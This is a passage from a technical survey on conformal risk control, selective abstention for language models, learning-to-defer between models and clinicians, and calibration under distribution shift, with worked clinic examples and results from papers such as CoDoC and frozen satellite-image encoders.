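In some tasks an error is a matter of degree. A model that outlines a growth in a medical image may miss a tenth of it or all of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases as a setting λ becomes more cautious. For the image, λ could control how many doubtful pixels the outline includes. The builder picks the smallest λ for which

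(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

The proof resembles the rank argument. If the new example's loss were known, the builder could use λ′, the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The builder doesn't know the new loss and substitutes B, the largest possible loss, which makes the chosen λ at least as cautious as λ′. Greater caution cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at λ is also at most α.

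Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the rule requires (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most nine misses. The smallest threshold that meets this limit is the 90th smallest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut. They used the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss and set α to 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. An average loss of 10% doesn't rule out missing some polyps completely, so a hospital that cared most about missing whole polyps would need a different loss.

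The guarantee depends on the loss never rising as λ becomes more cautious. Selective risk does not meet this condition, as shown by the earlier example with ten messages, where it rose from 14% to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can be very conservative.

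They also suggested applying a similar correction to the average loss rather than to each example's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this gives a lower risk curve, but the rule then compares the curve with α directly, without the allowance for the unseen example, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises makes the chosen setting stable, meaning that adding one example cannot change it in a harmful way. Second, this stability controls the risk. A procedure that is stable for another reason can therefore also have a guarantee.

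### Abstaining on open-ended questions

When a language model writes free text, there is no list of possible answers to score. One solution is to return a single answer instead of a set, and use risk control to decide when to abstain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did this in 2024, scoring each answer by how many other samples match it. The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. A stricter threshold never increases this loss, so the risk-control rule applies.

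With 1,000 calibration questions and an α of 0.05, the rule gives the lowest threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers. If that threshold releases half of all answers, the selective risk is nearly 10%, because the 5% limit is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones.

Errors that the model repeats in every sample still limit the wrapper. In the earlier case, where the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample for 90 of the clinic's 1,000 messages, the wrapper would have to abstain on every message to meet a 5% error target.

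Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with a Gemini Pro model. On Temporal Sequences, which asks when someone could have gone somewhere, they used 3,200 calibration questions and a target of 10%. Using match counts gave wrong answers on 6.5% of questions and abstained on 11.2%. Using a plain threshold on the answer's log-probability, without the small conformal correction, gave wrong answers on 8.2% and abstained on 22.8%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probability did about as well as match counts.

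The error rates come from an automatic judge that graded thousands of long answers. The researchers checked the judge on 100 answers and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher in expectation. The true rate could therefore be as high as 11.5% where the judge measured 6.5%, which would put it above the target.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that a limit on wrong answers over all questions is less useful than one on the answers actually given. They first fix the answer rate. The same rank rule, applied to uncertainty scores, gives a threshold that releases a new answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and this step needs no labels. They then use Bayes' rule to bound the chance that a released answer is right:

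P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n,

where c of the n calibration answers are right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. For example, if 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the target answer rate is 80% and 1 − β is 0.9, the bound is 67%.

The paper presents this as a finite-sample guarantee, but the formula treats c/n, an estimate, as the model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy in the example were 57% rather than 60%, the bound would fall to 64%. A builder who needs a strict limit on selective risk should use a binomial bound instead.

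The paper's other contribution is the uncertainty score, which uses the model's hidden states and especially its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that researchers associate with stored facts. For each token in the answer, the score measures how much these blocks contribute to the hidden state, how far the state rotates from one step to the next, and how closely the state points in the direction typical of correct answers. A small trained model combines these measurements with the token's probability.

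On six question sets with Gemma 3 4B, the resulting AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. It was higher than that of eight other signals on every set, by 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and by 0.16 on TruthfulQA. Part of the advantage may come from training on labels, which most of the other signals do not use. Released answers were right 75% of the time on average, the highest accuracy of any signal tested.

### One attempt under a token limit

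Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute when each involves thousands of tokens of reasoning. The method in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) needs only one attempt per problem, and is applied to models that must finish within a fixed number of tokens. Without intervention, these models often ran out of tokens before answering. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer produced many more right answers, but also many more wrong ones.

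Their method, Tail-CRC, has a training stage and a calibration stage. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers under the token limit, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers then freeze the model and add a wrapper:

1. For each token after the reasoning ends, compute the surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.
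2. Average the highest 10% of these surprises to get the score.
3. Choose a cut-off by conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer released.
4. For a new problem, release the answer if its score is below the cut-off.

With 300 calibration problems and α = 0.065, (n + 1)α is 19.6, which rounds down to 19. The cut-off is the 19th lowest score among the wrong calibration answers, so 18 wrong answers pass. The expected rate of wrong answers on new problems is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

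The table gives results for Qwen3 8B with this target on two sets of mathematics problems. It shows right and wrong answers as percentages of all problems.

| Problems and token limit | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after | Selective risk, before | Selective risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 41.4 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 7.1 | 31% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8K | 57.5 | 26.4 | 39.1 | 5.9 | 31% | 13% |
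| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3 | 30.3 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 51% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 52% | 27% |

The wrapper kept the rate of wrong answers near the target, but on Omni-MATH it also withheld about half of the right answers, and more than a quarter of the released answers were still wrong. The 7.1% in the first row is above the 6.5% target, but the guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets. Across 2,000 random splits at the 4K limit, the average was 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

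Chen and Li also tried to certify selective risk with Learn then Test, the hypothesis-testing method from the previous section. On Omni-MATH, it could certify only 3 of 72 combinations of model, token limit and target, all at a target of 30%. Limiting wrong answers over all problems is much easier, partly because unanswered problems don't count as wrong.

The choice of score made a large difference. On Omni-MATH at the 4K limit, the probability of the final answer alone had an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.756 for the average of the top 10% of surprises. A short wrong integer can have a higher probability than a longer correct expression. Adding up all the surprises penalised long answers so heavily that in one setting the AUROC was 0.111, far worse than chance. But a plain average over the answer's tokens did about as well as the top-10% average, with each better in 18 of 36 settings.

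The experiments also support keeping abstention out of training. When Chen and Li trained the model with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, wrong answers on DAPO at the 4K limit fell from 18.9% to 10.2%, but right answers also fell, from 41.4% to 29.4%. The model ran out of tokens more often, which carried no penalty. Tail-CRC gave more right answers (33.9%) and fewer wrong ones (7.1%) than the penalty-trained model, and a builder can change its target by moving the cut-off, without retraining.

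Risk control can also determine when a model should stop reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes a method that checks a signal such as confidence at each step. The method stops the model if the current answer is probably right or if the problem is probably too hard to solve within the token limit. The user sets a tolerated error rate, such as the share of early-stopped answers that are wrong. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) argues that any such rule should first beat a fixed token limit chosen with the same statistical care. It also counts the tokens used to produce provisional answers, which can offset part of the reduction from stopping early.

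### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer is often partly right, and abstaining discards the true parts too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove doubtful claims until the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability. A vaguer statement works like a larger answer set because it is compatible with more possible facts. For example, "a respiratory infection" acts as a set containing both influenza and a cold, and the statement is true when the set contains the true cause.

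The procedure uses a language model to split an answer into claims and score each one, for example by counting how many of five more sampled answers contain it. A person marks each claim in the calibration answers true or false. For each calibration answer, the builder finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. The builder then sorts these n thresholds in ascending order and uses the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The rank argument applies as before, with each answer's threshold in place of its score.

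Suppose the clinic's model writes a reply with four claims.

| Claim | Samples that also make it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The symptoms fit influenza | 5 of 5 | yes |
| Most people recover within two weeks | 5 of 5 | yes |
| Antibiotics will shorten the illness | 3 of 5 | no |
| Rest and fluids help | 2 of 5 | yes |

This reply needs a threshold of 4, which also removes the true claim about rest. With 49 calibration replies and an α of 0.2, the wrapper uses the 40th smallest of the 49 thresholds. If a false claim appears in all five samples, no threshold up to 5 removes it, so the reply is safe only when empty. If more than 9 of the 49 replies contain such a claim, the wrapper will delete every claim in every reply.

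Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 and marked the claims themselves, using 50 answers from each of three datasets. On short biographies, about 25% of the original answers contained no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept roughly half the claims. On questions typed into Google's search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

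With so few answers, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the calibration set. When the researchers repeatedly fitted the threshold on half of the answers and tested it on the other half, accuracy averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

Filtering claims one by one suits biographies better than reasoning, where removing one step can leave later steps unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

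## Deciding when to hand a case to a person or another model

The clinic's costs give every abstention a fixed value of 1, whatever happens to the message afterwards. But someone usually has to deal with the message, and that person can also be wrong. Handing over a case helps only if the recipient does better on that particular input. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a melanoma detector that is unreliable on tumours without pigment, which a doctor may be even worse at recognising. Madras and colleagues call the problem of deciding when to hand over a case "learning to defer", and show that abstention is the special case in which the recipient's loss is the same on every input.

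### Comparing the model with the recipient

Let p_m be the probability that the model's answer to an input is right, p_e the probability that the recipient's would be, and c the cost of asking, measured in wrong answers. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − p_m, and handing it over costs 1 − p_e + c. A handover is therefore cheaper when

p_e − c > p_m.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for two fixed classifiers. At the clinic, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10 and a nurse's time might count as a loss of 0.2 per message, so c is 0.02.

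| Message | Model right | Nurse right | Cost of keeping | Cost of handing over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.12 | hand over |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 | keep |

Any threshold on the model's confidence that hands over A also hands over B, so no threshold can hand over A and keep B. The comparison assumes that someone has to answer. If the clinic could leave both messages unanswered, that would cost even less at its original prices.

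If staff time is the constraint, the builder can limit the share of inputs handed over instead of setting c. The best rule is then to rank inputs by p_e − p_m and hand over those with the largest difference.

A confidence threshold is enough when the recipient is equally accurate on every input. If the nurse were right on 90% of messages of every kind, the clinic should hand over a message whenever p_m is below 0.88. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold can fail when the recipient is a specialist who is excellent on some inputs but worse than the model on others. It can also fail when an input's label is unreliable, because confidence is low but a second opinion is no better than the first. The threshold also requires a calibrated p_m, since overconfidence would prevent some messages from reaching the nurse when they should.

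### Training the predictor and the rule together

Madras and colleagues trained one system to produce both a prediction and a probability of passing the case to a decision-maker. The training loss included the system's loss on the cases it kept and the decision-maker's loss on those it passed on. In one test, the system predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A simulated decision-maker had extra information, but the researchers flipped 30% of its answers for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations still beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier, because they passed on more of the older defendants. A threshold on the model's score couldn't have adapted in this way, because the decision-maker's reliability depended on age, which the threshold didn't use.

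The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, because it changes in jumps as the weights change. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum also leads to the best possible decisions under the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a consistent surrogate for tasks with many classes. They add a "defer" output to the usual K classes and minimise

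−log s_y − 1[m = y] log s_d,

where s_y is the softmax probability of the true class, s_d that of deferring, m the expert's answer, and 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. For a given input, the minimum is at

s_k = P(y = k | x)/(1 + p_e) and s_d = p_e/(1 + p_e).

The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the highest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the top class is. If we ignore the cost of asking the expert, message A would get 0.447 for its top class and 0.474 for deferring, so the system would defer. Message B would get 0.387 for its top class and 0.355 for deferring, so the system would keep it.

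Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss from Madras and colleagues is not consistent when extended to many classes. In their test on CIFAR-10 images, a system trained with it never deferred. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping every case appeared best. But consistency is a limited guarantee because, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out, its basic definition assumes a free choice among all possible functions, and a real network can represent only some of them.

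Joint training also changes what the predictor learns. If the nurse is excellent at recognising allergies, a small model can leave allergies to the nurse and get better at separating influenza from colds. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with linear models, two groups of cases and an expert who handled one group as well as possible. Over 200 trials, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the classifier separately and then comparing its confidence with the expert's. This gain appeared only when training did not reward the classifier for fitting cases the expert had answered correctly. That classifier would probably do badly on those cases if the expert were unavailable.

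### Learning only the handover rule

With a frozen predictor, the builder can learn only the handover rule. Researchers call this two-stage or post-hoc deferral, and *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) links its development to the rise of large pretrained models. One of the methods that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Collect labelled cases with the frozen predictor's answer and the recipient's own answer to each.
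2. Give each case a target of 1 if only the recipient is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a small model g(x) to predict the target by least squares. Its output estimates p_e − p_m.
4. Hand over a new case when g(x) > c.

If the recipient is a larger model, another version trains g to predict that model's confidence on the new case, then subtracts the frozen predictor's confidence from the prediction. Obtaining the larger model's actual confidence would require running it on every case, which the gate is meant to avoid.

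Suppose the clinic's 1,000 calibration messages divide up like this:

| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 700 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 120 | 80 |

The model is right on 80% of messages and the nurse on 82%. At a c of 0.02, sending everything to the nurse would gain nothing. A perfect rule would hand over only the 120 messages in the lower left and reach 92%, which is the maximum because the nurse is also wrong on the model's other 80 errors. A real rule will fall short of 92% because it has to select those 120 messages without access to the correct answers.

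### Density-ratio deferral

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, instead ask what mix of inputs each predictor would do well on. They define an "ideal distribution" for the model and another for the expert. Each reweights the real data to favour low-loss cases, with a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. An input that is much more typical of the expert's ideal distribution than of the model's should go to the expert.

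With one choice of penalty, a case with loss ℓ gets a weight of exp(−ℓ/γ), where γ controls how strongly the weights favour low-loss cases. The builder enters every labelled case twice in a binary classification task, once labelled "model" with the model's weight and once labelled "expert" with the expert's weight. The builder then trains a small network to tell the two versions apart, uses its score in place of the ratio of the two distributions, and hands the inputs that score lowest for "model" to the expert.

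For example, with γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for an error, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.135. On message A, the expected weights are 0.870 for the model and 0.914 for the nurse, a ratio of 0.95. On message B, they are 0.654 and 0.611, a ratio of 1.07. If asking the nurse carries no penalty, a threshold of 1 correctly sends A to the nurse and leaves B with the model.

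When asking has a cost, a ratio is not equivalent to a difference. Suppose that on another message the model were right with probability 0.05 and the nurse with probability 0.10. The nurse's advantage would be the same as on message A, but the ratio would be 0.81, so this message would be handed over before message A. Soen and colleagues prove that with a loss of 0 or 1, the method can still recover the optimal rule for a given cost if the model and the expert have suitably different values of γ, but their main experiments used the same value for both.

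In these experiments, a small frozen image classifier could defer to another, usually larger one. The images came from CIFAR-100 and from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The researchers tested classifiers trained on clean data, on data with wrong labels in some classes, and on data with few examples of most classes. They also tested deferring to an expert that had seen only 20% of the training images outside its speciality. They compared the density-ratio method with a confidence threshold, a two-stage surrogate loss and the two methods from Jitkrittum and colleagues.

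On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. On the altered datasets, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. The confidence threshold and the two-stage surrogate did extremely badly on skin images with a specialist expert. Predicting the difference in correctness beat the density-ratio method in that test and on CIFAR-100 with few examples of most classes, but it failed on tissue images with a specialist, where one of the two density-ratio variants also lost accuracy. The results support testing several rules when the recipient is a specialist. They are weaker evidence about handing cases to people, because every expert was another classifier and the deferral rule always had clean labels to learn from.

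### CoDoC in breast-cancer screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied two-stage deferral to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). Their system, CoDoC, wraps a diagnostic model that hospitals may, for regulatory or commercial reasons, be unable to modify. It uses only the model's confidence score to determine whether to accept the model's diagnosis or send the image to clinicians.

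Fitting CoDoC requires the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' decision for each case in a tuning set. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups, defined by whether the patient has the disease and whether the clinicians thought so. It uses these distributions to calculate whether the clinicians or the model would do better at each score. A setting determines how much sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects) counts relative to specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system clears). CoDoC smooths the estimates because diseased cases are rare. For UK breast screening, the researchers fitted the rule on 12,169 cases, only 243 of them cancers, and without smoothing many different score ranges would have fitted equally well.

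The table shows results in per cent for 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. In double reading, the UK standard, two people read each image and a third may arbitrate.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
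| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. The specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to a fifth in false positives. With only a first reader and a preference for specificity, CoDoC needed 0.15 human readings per woman. They describe this version as more accurate than double reading, but it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers.

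In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, no handover rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant improvement. CoDoC also has the same limitation as the score threshold in the test with defendants, since it can't recognise a kind of image that clinicians find difficult unless the score reflects it.

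The UK test used clinicians' decisions from past records, so no clinician in it was working with CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the work.

More recent methods add choices that CoDoC doesn't have. Mao and colleagues study two-stage rules that choose among several recipients, including the frozen predictor. The method in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also chooses what extra information to give the recipient. Suppose the clinic's model is right with probability 0.82, and the nurse with probability 0.80, or 0.92 with the patient's records. If an error counts as a loss of 1, asking the nurse adds 0.02 and fetching the records adds 0.05, then keeping the message has an expected loss of 0.18. Handing it over has an expected loss of 0.22 without the records and 0.15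 with them, so the clinic should send the nurse both the message and the records.

### Too few expert labels

To compare its nurse with the model, the clinic needs the nurse to answer many messages that the model could have handled, without seeing the model's answers. The nurse and the model are both right or both wrong on 780 of the 1,000 messages, so those messages provide little information about whom to prefer. Estimates for narrower groups are rough. If the nurse is right on 45 of 50 similar messages, the standard error of that 90% is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point net advantage that the decision on message A depends on.

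Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to work with few expert labels. They simulated an expert with 95.2% accuracy and used the expert's answers to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to train a network that predicts when the expert is wrong. They then used the network's predictions in place of the missing expert labels on 50,000 other images. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate and answered 52% of images itself. A simpler method, which compares model and expert confidence, was 95.1% accurate and answered 79% itself. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from using the expert more often. The simpler method roughly matched the expert's accuracy while sending the expert about a fifth of the images.

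A small expert sample can also hide unequal treatment. In another simulation, a classifier flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often when they were in African-American English, with a gap in false-positive rates of 0.226. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03. Combining the two by confidence widened the gap to 0.449. A builder should therefore measure error rates by group for the combined system as well as for its parts.

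### Recipients who change or have a queue

If a new nurse is right on 86% of messages like A instead of 90%, the clinic should no longer hand those messages to the nurse. The old rule would still hand them over, and a monitor that checks only the messages and the model's scores would show nothing unusual. Researchers have begun to study this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). Estimating p_e and p_m separately helps because the builder then has to refit only the nurse's side. If the predictor was trained jointly with the old nurse, it may need retraining too.

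Even an unchanged nurse becomes a worse choice as work piles up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of waiting to the cost of review. In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish one question per round with probability 0.35 and are always right. If b questions are already waiting, a new one waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average. For the last question of the day, which cannot delay any later ones, this gives:

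| Questions already waiting | Expected waiting cost | Hand over if p_m is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

With no queue, the threshold would be 0.75. Earlier in the day, the calculation also has to include the effect on later questions.

Saketos and colleagues also study how to learn p_m while the system runs. The system gets feedback on the model's answer only if it hands the question to the expert, and only after the expert has finished. If the model happens to be right on the first few questions at some confidence level, a simple average may lead the system to keep all later ones, so it gets no more labels that could correct the average. Their algorithm instead uses a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy, so it keeps handing over questions until it has enough evidence.

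They tested it with two Qwen models, using agreement among 20 samples as the confidence signal. When all 20 samples agreed on a medical question, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A rule that treated agreement as a calibrated probability had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning algorithm, measured against a policy that knew the true accuracies. On mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the rule was competitive with the main algorithm. The method assumes that experts are always right, so it would need to be extended to handle a case like message B.

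### People who see only the hard cases

A nurse who is right on 90% of all messages may do worse on those that are difficult for the model. Estimating p_e from similar messages corrects for that, but not for changes in how the nurse works after the wrapper is installed. A nurse who gets only difficult messages may tire sooner, or may come to expect serious illness because it is much more common among the messages they now see. Saketos and colleagues mention that low-confidence questions may also take longer to review, though their own model omits this possibility.

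Labels collected before launch can't reveal such changes, and neither could the past readings used to test CoDoC. On messages like A, a fall of more than 3 percentage points in the nurse's accuracy would make the handover a mistake. The clinic could check for this by finding the true cause of a sample of handed-over messages and comparing the nurse's accuracy on them with the original estimate. It could also send the nurse a small random share of the messages that the model would normally keep. This would take some extra time, but it would make the nurse's mix of cases less extreme and provide labels for messages that would otherwise have none.

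## Testing the wrapper under distribution shift

A handover rule goes out of date when a new nurse arrives, and other wrappers can go out of date too. A fitted temperature, an abstention threshold and a conformal cut-off all depend on how scores related to correctness in the calibration set. If that relation changes, the wrapper still applies the old one. Suppose the clinic's answers with a score of 0.9 used to be right 90% of the time and are now right 70% of the time. The wrapper still releases them, although releasing one now carries an average loss of 3, compared with 1 for abstaining.

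The total cost can rise sharply while the scores look normal. If the threshold releases answers to 500 of 1,000 messages and 25 of them are wrong, the total cost is 750. If 150 are wrong after a shift, the answer rate is still 50%, but the total cost is 2,000, twice the clinic's cost of abstaining on every message.

A shift can make the scores too high or too low, worsen how they rank answers, or both. The table shows the accuracy of answers at two scores before any shift and after each of two shifts.

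| Score | Before | After, ranking intact | After, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 70% | 70% |

If the ranking is intact, the clinic can raise its threshold and still release the answers scored at 0.98, because their 92% accuracy is above the 90% the clinic requires. If the ranking is lost, no threshold on this signal is useful. Refitting or importance weighting can sometimes repair a wrapper, but the builder first has to find out whether the ranking is intact.

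### Temperature scaling as the shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made an early large-scale comparison of confidence methods under shift. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. The correct labels did not change. They fitted temperature scaling on undistorted images only. Its ECE stayed low under slight distortion and rose significantly as the distortion increased.

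On these images, temperature scaling still did better than no correction. Averaging ten independently trained networks usually did better still, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values, and the scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

A single temperature can only correct the calibration error present when it was fitted. Suppose a two-class model's answers at 0.90 confidence were right 88% of the time on the calibration set. A temperature of 1.1 corrects this by lowering the confidence to 0.88. If a shift reduces the accuracy of these answers to 70%, the correct temperature is 2.6, but the wrapper still uses 1.1 and reports 0.88.

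In the same study, two methods that modelled uncertainty only in the network's last layer did worse than the plain network on distorted images. This matters for frozen predictors because a builder who can't retrain the rest of the network may have only that layer to work with.

### Frozen satellite-image encoders

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Beyond Accuracy*. They froze 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a vector of features, and trained only a linear classifier on the features to classify scenes in four datasets. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and the last was a simple baseline.

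For each encoder and dataset, the researchers fitted a temperature on 400 clean images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severity levels. Cloud covered about 20% of pixels at the lowest level and the whole image at the highest. The table shows average accuracy over all 16 encoders, and average ECE without temperature scaling for the two main groups.

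| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, Earth-observation encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

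Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the Earth-observation group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general group. The classifiers were already well calibrated on clean images, so the fitted temperatures changed their confidence very little. Ovadia and colleagues may have seen some benefit on distorted images because their networks were more overconfident to begin with.

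Individual encoders showed larger changes than these averages, in both directions. At the same severity, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.066 for the Prithvi encoder and raised it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature would have sharpened its probabilities, which is the wrong correction for an overconfident model.

Calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoder rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings by ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3 had a τ of 0.07, while those at severities 3 and 5 had a τ of 0.72. A test under moderate cloud therefore predicts the ranking under heavy cloud much better than a clean test does. The result may not carry over to other kinds of damage, since Swin-Tiny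 had the lowest ECE under moderate and heavy cloud but was only average under motion blur.

### Alternatives to a single temperature

Lehmann and colleagues also averaged five linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features. This reduced ECE for most encoders at cloud severity 3, by as much as 0.093, but left large errors. For Prithvi, averaging lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles consisted of whole networks, which can respond differently to a distorted image. Five classifiers on one encoder all receive the same distorted features, which probably limits how much their predictions can differ.

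The researchers also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which computes a distribution over possible functions instead of fitting a single one. It was about as accurate and roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it raised ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. It was also harder to fit. The first version gave unstable results for several encoders, so the researchers had to change its kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs. A system that mostly receives clear images would therefore be less well calibrated on most of its inputs in exchange for less overconfidence under heavy cloud.

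### Abstaining on clouded images

Lehmann and colleagues then measured how much accuracy improved when each model withheld its least confident 10% of answers. The improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders, withholding those answers eventually lowered accuracy slightly.

Some of this decline is arithmetic, because even if all the withheld answers are wrong, accuracy can rise only from a to a/0.9, and that gain is small when a is low. The researchers also measured the excess area, which is the area between the actual risk–answer-rate curve and a perfect one. With accuracy a, ranking the answers randomly would give an excess area of about −a ln a. The table compares the measured areas with this value, calculated from the average accuracies.

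| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Measured excess area | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess area for a random order | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.285 |

The measured area is about 26% of the area for a random ranking on clean images, 51% at severity 3 and 71% at severity 5. Confidence still ranks answers better than chance under cloud, but much less well than on clean images. At severity 5, few answers would be worth releasing even with a perfect ranking.

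Confident errors are the main problem for a threshold. The researchers counted wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features had moved by more than the median amount. Across all the corruptions, these errors averaged 14% of predictions for the Earth-observation encoders and 6% for the general ones. A gate with the clinic's threshold of 0.9 would release all of them.

One possible explanation is that the Earth-observation encoders' features changed less when an image was corrupted. Their features averaged 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged arrangement, compared with 0.61 for the general encoders. If the features barely change, the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest confident errors of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and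 training method, so the comparison can't show that training on satellite images causes overconfidence.

The corruptions were synthetic, and even a person might not be able to classify the scene under full cloud. The results for moderate cloud and motion blur are therefore more relevant to everyday use than those for the most extreme corruptions.

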